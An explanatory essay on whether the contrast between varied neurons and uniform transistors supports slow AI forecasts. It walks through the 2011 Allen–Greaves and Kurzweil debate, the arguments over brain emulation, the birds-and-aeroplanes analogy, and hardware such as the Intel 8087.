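# Brains, computer hardware and AI forecasts: the argument from identical transistors and its limits

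## What is being compared: the parts of a brain and the parts of a computer

Some people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence have argued that machine intelligence will come slowly because a brain consists of countless different, individually shaped parts, while a computer consists of identical transistors. The usual reply is that computers also have specialised parts, such as units for sound, graphics and floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers in a form like scientific notation).

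The argument and the reply concern parts of different sizes, so both claims can be true. A transistor is a component, which here means the smallest part under comparison. Its counterpart in the brain is a nerve cell or a connection between nerve cells. A graphics unit is a functional unit, a large group of components that does one job, and its counterpart is something like a brain region. What either claim implies for a forecast depends on how small parts combine into large ones, and chips and brains differ a good deal in this.

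### From switches to processors

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. *Processors*, a page of introductory course notes from the University of Illinois, describes the two kinds that chips use. One kind connects two wires when a voltage reaches its control terminal and disconnects them when the voltage goes away; the other kind does the opposite. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Even transistors of the same kind are not strictly identical, since each switches at a slightly different threshold voltage. Engineers therefore choose a voltage for 1 that is above every transistor's threshold and a voltage for 0 that is below every threshold. Transistors behave uniformly partly because engineers design around their differences.

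A few transistors make a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. Two transistors make a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Four make a simple AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Together, an AND gate and an XOR gate can add two one-digit binary numbers. The AND gate gives the left digit of the answer and the XOR gate gives the right, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is 2 in binary. Adding longer numbers takes a few more gates for each further digit, to handle the carrying. In principle, a designer can build any logical function from copies of a single kind of gate, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

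Memory is also built from gates. If gates feed their outputs back into their own inputs, the loop can hold a 1 or a 0 until something changes it. Such loops are the basis of registers, a processor's fastest memory. A memory array is a large grid of register-like cells, with a circuit that selects any one of them by its address. The central processing unit, or CPU, combines these parts. Course slides from Princeton University describe its work as a cycle in which it fetches the next instruction from memory, decodes it to find which operation it calls for, executes the operation, and repeats. Decoding needs no intelligence, because the bits of the instruction control selector circuits, which pick the values to work on and the arithmetic circuit whose result the CPU will keep.

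An adder, a memory array and the control circuits of a CPU contain the same two kinds of transistor, wired differently. A computer's functional units therefore differ from one another even though its components are nearly uniform. Most of the design work goes into the wiring. A memory array takes far less design work per transistor than a CPU because it repeats one small pattern.

### From neurons to the neocortex

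A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the standard account of how it works. Branching dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of both neurons, and most neuroscientists think this is the basis of learning and memory.

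The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than textbooks suggest. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the popular figure of 86 billion to a study of four male brains. A second study used the same method on five female brains and found an average of about 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The brain also has around 100 trillion synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

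Writers often compare neurons with transistors, as the neurobiologist Liqun Luo does in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), but the figures there show that the match is loose. A transistor has three terminals, while an average mammalian neuron takes input from about 1,000 others and sends output to about as many. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, millions of times more slowly than a computer performs additions, and the brain compensates by doing a great deal in parallel. Quanta Magazine reports that reproducing the behaviour of one biological neuron takes an artificial neural network of five to eight layers (a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units with adjustable connections). This suggests that a neuron is more like a small circuit than a single transistor. Small circuits in a computer vary too, so comparing varied neurons with identical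 transistors enlarges the contrast.

Still, neurons differ enormously. "No two neurons look alike; they're completely different," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine. Some excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. They also vary in size. James Simon, a physicist by training who wrote up a course of reading in neuroscience, reports that certain cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are about 5 micrometres across, that the cells they connect to have bodies about ten times as wide, and that the longest neurons in the body are more than a metre long.

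That remark is about individual cells rather than types of cell. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a survey that sorted more than three million cell nuclei from three donors' brains by the genes active in them. The researchers found 461 clusters and, within these, 3,313 subclusters. The totals depend on how finely one sorts, and they include cells other than neurons. Thousands of types is far more than the two kinds of transistor, but each subcluster must still cover tens of millions of cells on average. Most of the variety that Shine had in mind is therefore among cells of the same type.

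The brain stem and the hypothalamus, deep structures that regulate functions such as breathing and hunger, have many more types of neuron than the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, Axios reported in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023). Most of the human cortex is neocortex, a layered sheet that plays a large part in perception, language and planning. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the number of cortical neurons in humans at 12 to 16 billion, a minority of the brain's total.

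Regions are the brain's functional units. More than a century ago, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into about 52 regions by the arrangement of their cells, and later researchers linked several of them to particular functions. Simon recounts that patients with damage to Broca's area cannot produce speech correctly, while those with damage to Wernicke's area can speak but not understand. Yet regions with such different functions are made largely of the same kinds of cell. The Allen Institute reports that the same 24 subclasses of cell recur, in varying proportions, across eight areas of the human neocortex. The primary visual cortex differs most from the others, and Jorstad and colleagues (2023) found some excitatory neuron types that occur only there. The claim that brains are built from many different kinds of component therefore holds more strongly for the brain as a whole than for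 the neocortex, the part that matters most to forecasts about reasoning and language.

### Four levels of description

Calling a brain or a computer "uniform" or "heterogeneous" means little without specifying which parts are being compared. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying a computing system at three levels: the task it performs, the algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. AI forecasts based on brains need a slightly different division, with two levels for hardware and a separate level for what the system has learned.

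| Level of description | In a brain | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Neurons and synapses; thousands of cell types | Transistors, of two basic kinds |
| Functional units | Regions, such as the visual cortex or the cerebellum | Adders, memory arrays, CPUs, graphics processors |
| Algorithm | The procedures by which circuits process signals and adjust synaptic weights; mostly unknown | The procedure a program follows, including any rule for learning |
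| Learned content | What experience has stored in the synapses | What training has stored in a model's weights |

The last row is easy to overlook because, in a brain, it shares its material with the first. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes the MICrONS project's reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A full inventory of those synapses would mix the design that mice inherit with whatever this mouse had picked up from its surroundings. The two are easier to separate in a computer, because an artificial neural network's weights are numbers in memory, and engineers can replace all of them without changing the transistors.

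Understanding a brain at one level does not guarantee understanding it at the next. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still lacked the strengths of the connections and a good account of what the circuits compute.

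### What a general-purpose computer can do

Specialised circuits make a computer faster, but they do not increase the range of computations it can perform. Turing explained why in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered machines that jump between a finite number of distinct states, as digital circuits do. A table listing the next state for every combination of present state and input describes such a machine completely. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can store the table, or an equivalent program, and follow it step by step to produce the same outputs as the original machine. Hence, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to build a new machine for each new kind of computation. A CPU without a multiplying circuit can multiply by repeated addition, and a computer without a graphics processor can still draw the picture. Both take longer because the CPU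 needs a sequence of instructions to do what a special-purpose circuit does at once, and the delay can make a task impractical. The result covers only digital machines. Voltages in neurons vary continuously, so extending it to brains also requires the assumption that a sufficiently fine digital approximation can perform the same tasks, which Carlsmith grants at the outset.

### Forecasts from design and forecasts from quantity

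AI forecasters reason from the brain in two main ways. In an argument from design, the forecaster estimates how many discoveries and years of engineering are needed before a machine can do what a brain does. Allen and Greaves's 2011 case against human-level AI by 2045 is an example. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, it depends on the difficulty of getting the software. In an argument from quantity, the forecaster estimates how much computation a brain's work requires, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and extends the trend in computer hardware to find the year when it reaches that figure. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind.

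The basic objection to arguing from quantity alone is that hardware does nothing without software, and the software might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this problem and offered further arguments to meet it. Machine learning has since changed the problem, because training adjusts a neural network's weights until the network performs well, without an engineer writing out the procedure it ends up using. Training takes a lot of computation. By figures that Carlsmith cites, one image-recognition network needs about 10 billion operations to classify a picture and took about a billion times as many to train. But in Carlsmith's description, training produces software that people would not otherwise know how to make. To that extent, enough computation can substitute for design.

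The two approaches disagree mainly about how far the substitution goes. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that it goes a long way, and that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. Evolution produces intricate designs whether or not simple ones would work. An animal's brain would use far too much energy if it were ten times larger, so natural selection favours clever, efficient designs that an engineer with a bigger machine could do without. As a precedent, Kokotajlo cites aeroplanes, which arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, while much about how birds fly was still unknown. Kokotajlo rightly calls this weak evidence, since it is a single case and nobody had checked whether other inventions with a biological model followed the same course.

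According to the same essay, a good argument from design would have to show that advanced AI probably needs some property of the brain, and that engineers will not find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computation. Variety among neurons could be such a property. Quanta Magazine reports that, in preliminary work, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found that artificial neurons learned better when they fired at different rates. But the group added that variety in software. The contrast between neurons and transistors would delay AI only if the brain's variety did something that varied circuits, programs and learned weights cannot do on top of uniform components.

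## Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil, 2011: identical transistors and the complexity brake

In October 2011 MIT Technology Review published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and set up the Allen Institute, whose researchers later sorted the brain's cells into thousands of subclusters. He and Greaves were arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity at about 2045. In this debate, the singularity is the point at which machines far exceed human intelligence and improve too fast for people to foresee the results. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, the article appeared in the week of the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), and by then bloggers had joined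 the debate.

Kurzweil derived the date from a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that this law only describes the past and may stop holding at any time. The long extracts in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) show that their main objection was about software. Faster computers run today's programs faster, but human-level intelligence would take different and much better programs. Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write those without first understanding the foundations of human cognition.

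### The transistor sentence and its place in the argument

Allen and Greaves compare the brain with transistors in a single sentence of a paragraph about why that understanding will come slowly. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the paragraph in *The Complexity Brake*. The paragraph opens with the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's name for a pattern they see throughout science: the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is their example. They write that evolution has shaped every structure in it to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has "billions of identical transistors in regular memory arrays", controlled by a CPU "with a few different elements". They add that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

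The two halves of the contrast describe different levels. On the computer's side Allen and Greaves count transistors, which are components, while on the brain's side they speak of structures and circuits, which are closer to functional units. Still, the sentence has a clear job in their case, which one can set out as follows:

1. Evolution and the environment have shaped each of the brain's structures individually.
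2. A computer's parts are identical, apart from a few different elements in the CPU.
3. Nobody can write software with human-level intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of the brain.
4. That understanding comes slowly, because of the complexity brake, and will not arrive by 2045.

Therefore, there will be no singularity by 2045.

The transistor contrast (premises 1 and 2) supports only premise 4. If every circuit in the brain differs from every other, studying one reveals little about the next, and neuroscience will progress slowly. Premise 2 only gives an example of something easier to understand, and Allen and Greaves could have deleted it without weakening their forecast.

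The forecast depends on premise 3. Suppose engineers found a way to build human-level software without neuroscience. They could then agree that neurons vary endlessly, that transistors do not, and that the brain will remain mysterious for centuries, and still expect the singularity by 2045. Now suppose that neurons were as alike as transistors but hard to study for some other reason, perhaps because instruments could not record enough of them at once. Premises 3 and 4 would still lead to Allen and Greaves's conclusion, without the contrast between neurons and transistors.

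Allen and Greaves gave reasons for premise 3. AI Impacts reads them as considering three ways to get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. They rejected duplication because they thought it would require much of the same understanding. They argued against building from scratch by pointing to how narrow existing programs were. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and the best programs for medical diagnosis could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Allen also considered the knowledge of Watson, IBM's question-answering program, brittle and confined to particular domains. This was a fair description of AI in 2011, but the forecast depended on programs staying narrow, and developers have since built much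 broader language models without a theory of the brain.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil began by complaining that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay. He had written the book largely to answer objections like theirs, including that software was not keeping up with hardware and that the brain was too complicated. The objections are not wrong just because they were old, but Kurzweil also disputed several of them in detail.

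Kurzweil answered the objection that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law by comparing it to the behaviour of gases. The laws of thermodynamics predict the properties of a whole gas very well, even though nobody can predict where one particle will go. Likewise, the overall trend in computing power per dollar is smooth, even though single technology projects are unpredictable. When engineers reached the limits of shrinking vacuum tubes, they searched harder for a replacement and the larger trend continued. The comparison is loose because physicists can explain why the motions of particles average out, and nobody has an equally good theory of inventions. The comparison also answers only the weaker half of Allen and Greaves's case. Price and capacity are measures of hardware, and Allen and Greaves could accept all of Kurzweil's curves and still doubt that understanding of the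 brain would follow a similar one.

Kurzweil argued that the brain's structures and circuits are massively repeated. He called it "simply impossible" for every one of them to be unique, partly because the genome is too small to specify them all, an argument that other writers soon took up. In his view, the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and the cerebellum contains billions of copies of its own patterns.

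This attack on premise 1 is partly right. The same 24 subclasses of cell do recur across the areas of the human neocortex that researchers have compared. But regions with the same kinds of cell can be wired differently, so this doesn't show that a circuit is repeated. The figure of a billion was also a hypothesis about how the cortex works, not a count of structures that anatomists had identified. The human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, so a billion mechanisms would have only about 12 to 16 neurons each. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, which mostly sides with Allen, warns against judging the complexity of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, by that of the cerebellum.

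Kurzweil made a better point almost in passing: experience adds a great deal of information to a brain, but it does the same for AI systems. Allen and Greaves had attributed the individual shape of each circuit to "evolution and environmental factors" together. Whatever the environment contributed is learned, and an engineer who can build a system that learns does not have to design that part. Much of the variety visible under a microscope could therefore add nothing to the work of building an intelligent machine. In 2011 nobody knew how much of that variety came from the environment, and neither article offered an estimate.

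Kurzweil compared the brain to the pancreas, an organ that nobody thinks is beyond understanding. To model a pancreas, a researcher needs to understand how an islet cell, the kind that releases hormones such as insulin, does its job. The same explanation then applies to the other islet cells, and the researcher can leave out most of what each organelle (a working part inside the cell) does.

The pancreas example shows that a system can contain enormous detail and still have a simple description at the level that matters. This kind of simplification works well for the pancreas because physiologists already know what the organ is for. They can check whether a model releases the right amount of insulin at a given level of blood sugar, and leave out any detail that does not affect the answer. Cortical neurons are harder to test this way, because what a neuron contributes depends on which others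 it connects to and how strongly, and in most cases researchers do not know what the right output would be. The example is therefore a reason to expect that a simpler description of the brain exists, but it gives little idea of how long it will take to find.

Kurzweil also denied that he had proposed simulating an entire brain "bottom up" without understanding it. His plan was to study how each type of neuron works, find out how the functional modules connect, and use the resulting methods to guide the design of AI. This concedes something to premise 3, since it makes neuroscience a source of the software. His forecasts relied on neuroscience elsewhere too. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports that he predicted researchers would reverse engineer the brain by 2030.

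But Kurzweil added that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If AI could reach human-level intelligence in the same way, premise 3 was false and the complexity brake did not matter. This was the most damaging argument Kurzweil could have made, but he gave it only half a sentence in a defence of studying the brain.

Allen and Greaves had contrasted exponential progress in hardware with slow progress in software. Kurzweil replied that algorithms also improve quickly, citing figures from PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president. The figures came from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation at a research institute in Berlin. He considered a standard production-planning problem that can be solved by linear programming, a method for finding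 the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. If these gains were spread evenly over the 15 years, algorithms doubled the speed about once a year and processors about once every 18 months.

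These numbers refute any general claim that software stands still, but they do not measure progress towards intelligence. StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011) reproduces a passage that presents linear programming as "just one example" from numerical computing and explains that progress in speech recognition and translation is hard to quantify because much of it lies in quality rather than speed. *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site, criticises people who quote the figure without its context, though the passage there also mentions a gain of roughly 30,000 times in mixed integer programming, a related class of problems. In both classes, programmers were speeding up methods that already gave correct answers. Allen and Greaves were worried about tasks for which nobody had a working method, and speed-ups on solved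 problems are weak evidence of how long such tasks will take to solve.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Other critics challenged premise 3 more directly, arguing that if engineers could copy a working brain into software part by part, they would have human-level software whether or not anyone knew why it worked. Allen and Greaves had tried to rule out this approach, called brain emulation, with an analogy. They argued that simulating how a bird flies in various conditions requires more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the diagram does not show how the parts work together. They added that neuroscientists had made hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons into larger models, and that none had reproduced the real activity of an organism without extensive knowledge of what the neurons were for and how their connections changed.

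The economist Robin Hanson replied the same week on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* ("ems" are emulated brains). Hanson wrote that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly, regardless of what its makers knew about flight. They would need to understand flight to decide which details to leave out, but not if they could keep them all. Similarly, people can replay songs and films without understanding them because the recordings hold enough detail.

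Unlike a film, which has to reproduce only what happened in front of the camera, an emulated brain would have to respond sensibly to situations that never arose during the scan. Besides the scan, it would therefore need rules for how each neuron reacts and how each synapse changes. Hanson's argument still holds in a narrower form, because these rules concern components, and biologists might learn them without discovering the brain's algorithms, much as a technician could copy a chip gate by gate without knowing what program it runs. On this view, Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram is not enough but had not shown that the missing knowledge was a theory of cognition. The lack of a lifelike simulated roundworm fits both positions, since researchers had its wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, so nobody had tried Hanson's method with all the details in place.

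Hanson had debated much of this earlier in the year. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. A designed machine has a specification that lists which aspects of its behaviour matter, so the emulator can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification. Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, that brains exist to process signals, and that any good signal processor has to keep its signals separate from its other internal activity. An emulator would then need to reproduce only the signals. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, pointed out that identifying the signals and how the brain transforms them amounts to understanding the brain in some detail, which emulation was supposed to avoid. Lee was right about that version of the proposal. Hanson is left with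 the brute-force version, which needs much less insight but far more data and computation.

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon took the brute-force view in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), a day or so after Allen and Greaves's article appeared. He argued that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand, and that the resolution of brain scans was rising exponentially. Allen and Greaves had said that scans would need to capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed but saw no reason why scanners should not improve at this too, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging as an example.

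That was a poor example, because functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, in blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. An emulation would need data on single synapses and on events lasting thousandths of a second. Structural scanning has since made real progress, but a human brain is more than a million times larger than the piece of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project had reconstructed by 2025. Copying a brain without understanding it is possible in principle, but on this evidence it was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

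Of the two bloggers, Hanson wrote about what computers could do within a century, and Cannon wrote about simulating brains "sometime this century". Both were disputing the claim that the singularity was at least a lifetime away. Someone could accept everything they wrote and still think that Kurzweil's date was too early.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Allen and Greaves's bird was an awkward choice, because people learned to fly without simulating birds. As Hanson noted, engineers a century earlier had been much better at working out abstract principles of flight than at modelling a bird's body in detail, so they used the principles to build aeroplanes. The comparison was already familiar. In *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), a satirical essay by the webcomic Dresden Codak, a learned bird says that gliders are all very well, but that true artificial flight would mean synthesising the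 millions of cells in a wing. The bird's standard of success is the "Tern Test", in which a machine must convince an average bird that it is a bird.

Kokotajlo later worked out the comparison between AI and flight most fully, in a dialogue that pairs every reason for doubting that AI is near with a similar argument against flight from the late 1800s. The arguments against flight include that birds flap while machines have propellers, that birds regrow feathers, and that nobody knows how buzzards soar without moving their wings. These statements were all true, but people built aeroplanes anyway. More than a century later, there was still no full theory of flapping flight.

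Kokotajlo's claim that aeroplanes arrived once engines matched bird muscle began as a guess. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines, and the dates agreed with the claim. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment had decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. Figures for many engines were unavailable, however, and most of those for steam engines include the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo also did not think that power alone was enough, because somebody still has to find a design that works, although more power makes this easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

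This qualification matters for premise 3. The Wright brothers needed to understand something about lift and control, but they did not need to understand birds. Similarly, the builders of an intelligent machine could need some grasp of learning and reasoning in general while ignoring most of neuroscience. Allen and Greaves wrote as though understanding "cognition" and understanding the brain were one task. But the complexity brake they describe comes from the intricacy of a particular evolved organ, so it would slow the study of the brain without necessarily slowing the study of learning.

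Kokotajlo sketches a better argument from design, based on learning from few examples. A machine that learned much more slowly than people could still handle telephone calls, for which there is plenty of data, but by the time it had learned to run a company the world would have changed. If decades of work had failed to fix the problem, and larger networks improved only a little, there would be some reason to expect a long wait. Kokotajlo invented these details as an illustration and was not persuaded by them. The nearest equivalent in Allen and Greaves is the brittleness of the chess and medical programs. This is a better basis for a forecast than the variety of neurons because it was a relevant weakness that people could test in later systems.

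### Rates of progress and dates

Even if premise 3 is granted, premise 4 requires a threshold for how slow is too slow. AI Impacts considered this the weak point of the article. In its assessment, the disputed claims were that brain science and AI research were each moving too slowly to succeed by 2045, and the article did not contain enough evidence to judge either. People with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves, so AI Impacts treated both claims as open questions. Settling them would require comparable measures of how much each field had achieved and how quickly. Allen and Greaves asserted the rates of progress rather than measuring them, and nobody can calculate a date from "slow" and "far to go".

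Allen and Greaves relied instead on the history of neuroscience, which had advanced irregularly, through surprises such as long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use) and the discovery that the cortex is organised in columns. Irregular progress is a good reason to distrust a smooth curve like Kurzweil's. But an unpredictable breakthrough may come early as easily as late, so this history supports wider uncertainty about the date rather than a later date.

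The complexity brake has a similar problem. A forecast depends on whether the questions are getting harder faster than researchers' tools are getting better, and the article gave no figures for either. The neuroscientist Christof Koch attempted a calculation the following year, and Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connected it with Allen's brake. Kling thought that the brake also applied to cancer research and macroeconomics. A reader objected that the world had seemed hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had uncovered complexity that nobody had known about. The two readers can both be right, because a theory can settle old questions and open new ones.

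Kurzweil's predictions were easier to check. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century", or by about 2030. He usually gives the date as 2029, with the singularity following in 2045. "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever* (2025), quotes both years. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in a more recent book.

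Allen and Greaves named no year for human-level AI. They predicted that at the end of the century people would "still be wondering if the singularity is near". Hanson summarised this as a singularity more than a century away, which is a little stronger than what they wrote, since the century had 89 years left.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Machines match human intelligence | 2029 |
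| Kurzweil | Researchers reverse engineer the brain | 2030 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |
| Allen and Greaves | No singularity | Through 2100 |
| Hanson | Computers can simulate whole brains in low-level detail, if hardware trends continue | Within about a century of 2011 |
| Cannon | People can model and simulate human brains, if scanning trends continue | By 2100 |

As of December 2026, none of these dates has arrived, but people already disagree about whether the singularity has. *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (University of Sydney, 2026) argues that it has not, because a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does in use. Making a better model takes another training run, with new data and a great deal of hardware. The article accepts that AI models already help to improve some parts of their own systems.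 Progress could therefore accelerate from one model to the next without any single model changing its own weights, and whether this would count as a singularity depends on the definition. Premise 3 could be refuted before 2045 and without agreement on that definition, by a single program with human-level intelligence whose builders had no deep understanding of the brain.

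## The reply that computers have specialised parts too: sound, graphics and floating-point units

One reply to Allen and Greaves is that computers have specialised parts too. Besides memory and a CPU, a laptop has circuits for sound, graphics and floating-point arithmetic, and none of them would do another's job well. The reply is so common in conversation and on internet forums that it has no particular author.

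The most ambitious version of the reply also holds that the brain's variety of specialised parts is no reason to expect a long delay in developing AI. Engineers have repeatedly designed new circuits for tasks that a CPU performs too slowly, so a computer is already a collection of specialised parts, much as a brain is. On this view, if some part of intelligence turns out to need a special circuit, engineers can add one.

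Marcus (2015), a psychologist at New York University, made a similar reply in the New York Times. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* responds to critics who deny that the brain is a computer because brains do many things at once while computers do one thing at a time. Marcus answered that desktop computers had always done some work in parallel, because the hard-drive controller runs alongside the central processor, and that manufacturers had later added multicore processors and graphics processors. These examples refute the claim that computers are strictly serial, but Marcus was defending the idea that brains compute and drew no conclusion about when machines would match them.

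The same critics complain that nerve cells are too slow and variable to resemble transistors, which is closer to Allen and Greaves's contrast. In response, Marcus turned to a different kind of chip, the field-programmable gate array, which has many logic blocks that a user can configure individually. One block might do arithmetic, another process signals and a third look things up in a table. With Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, Marcus suggested that the brain might similarly consist of basic building blocks, for jobs such as constructing sequences, retrieving information from memory and routing it. An observer who examined a configured chip would find many different circuits, although the factory had made one repeated pattern. If brains are like that, much of their variety comes from settings, and this would be a better reply to Allen and Greaves than any list of specialised units. However,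 the three researchers offered the comparison as a starting point and had not yet identified the blocks.

Some people in online debates about AI reverse the reply, describing the brain as a collection of specialised modules and the laptop's processor as a general-purpose tool that is slow at everything because it is general. Others think this is backwards, since a person with pencil and paper can do many things that a laptop cannot, and the laptop is faster at most of what both can do. The first group uses "general" to mean the range of programs a CPU could run, while the second uses it to mean the range of tasks a person can already perform. A forecast of machine intelligence concerns the second kind of generality, which a computer gets from its software.

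### What the units do

A sound unit turns numbers into a changing voltage that drives a loudspeaker. Early sound chips made tones with counters. A counter that restarts every 2,273 ticks of a one-megahertz clock produces about 440 cycles a second, the A to which orchestras tune. Later units play back recorded samples, at 44,100 a second per channel for CD quality. A CPU can easily do the arithmetic, and in some early home computers it made sound by switching the loudspeaker on and off. But listeners can hear small timing errors, so the CPU had to keep interrupting its other work at exact moments. A separate circuit with its own clock and a small store of waiting samples handles the timing instead. It also includes a converter that can output many different voltages, while the logic circuits in a CPU use only two.

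A graphics processor calculates the colour of each dot, or pixel, on a screen. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million of them, so a game that redraws the screen 60 times a second needs about 124 million colours a second. Most of these come from the same short calculation on different numbers, and the result for one pixel seldom depends on the result for the next. A CPU core devotes much of its area to control, such as predicting which way a program will branch, so that it can run one unpredictable sequence of instructions quickly. A graphics processor uses that area for arithmetic, and a single instruction controls a whole row of arithmetic circuits at once. It therefore supports the reply only in part, because it adds variety to the computer as a whole but is more repetitive inside than the CPU.

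A floating-point unit does arithmetic on numbers written with a fraction and an exponent, such as 6.02 × 10²³, where the fraction is 6.02 and the exponent is 23. Early microprocessors worked directly only with whole numbers, but they could still do floating-point arithmetic in many small steps by handling the fraction and the exponent as separate whole numbers. Ken Shirriff, who reverse-engineers old chips, writes in *Die analysis of the 8087 math coprocessor's fast bit shifter* (2020) that floating-point hardware "didn't make floating-point operations possible, it just made them much faster".

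Manufacturers had commercial reasons for putting such functions on separate chips. Intel's *The 8086 Family User's Manual, Numerics Supplement* (1980) explains that a special-purpose processor can do its own kind of task simply and efficiently, and that several processors can work at the same time. Customers could also pay for only the capabilities they needed. The same family included the 8089, an input/output processor that moved data to and from other devices so that the CPU did not have to.

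### The Intel 8087 against software

Intel introduced the 8087 floating-point chip in 1980 as a companion to its 8086 and 8088 CPUs. According to Shirriff's *Instruction decoding in the Intel 8087 floating-point chip* (2026), it added 62 instructions and made design software, spreadsheets and flight simulators much faster. It had about 40,000 transistors and was more complicated than the 8086, which had 29,000.

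The 8087's circuits for addition differ from a CPU's. To add 5,000 and 3 in scientific notation, a person first writes them with the same exponent, as 5.000 × 10³ and 0.003 × 10³. The 8087 does the same in binary by shifting one of the fractions. An 8086 shifts a number one place at a time, which is slow when the exponents are far apart. The 8087 can shift a number by up to 63 places in one pass through two banks of switches. The first bank shifts it by 0 to 7 places and the second by 0 to 7 groups of eight places, so to shift a number by 29 places, the first bank shifts it by five places and the second by three groups.

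The two fractions then go to an adder, which has to carry digits from column to column. In 999,999 + 1 the carry passes through every column. The adder that Shirriff describes in *The adder at the heart of Intel's 8087 floating-point chip* (2026) is 69 columns wide. The circuit works out what every column would do with a carry, all at the same time. A column containing 1 and 1 creates a carry, one with 0 and 0 stops an incoming carry, and one with 0 and 1 passes it along. Each column sets a switch accordingly, and the carry then runs down a wire without waiting for a logic gate at every step. The signal weakens as it passes through the switches, so the circuit renews it every four columns. Even so, an addition takes two clock ticks.

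The 8087's shifter and adder use the same basic kind of transistor, but the shifter is a dense grid of switches and the adder is a chain of repeated blocks. The chip lacks the second kind of transistor that modern chips also use, although some of its transistors are larger than others because they drive long control lines. It also has a permanent store of constants, 80-bit registers (a typical CPU register of the time held 16 bits), and circuits that check for errors such as a result too large to represent.

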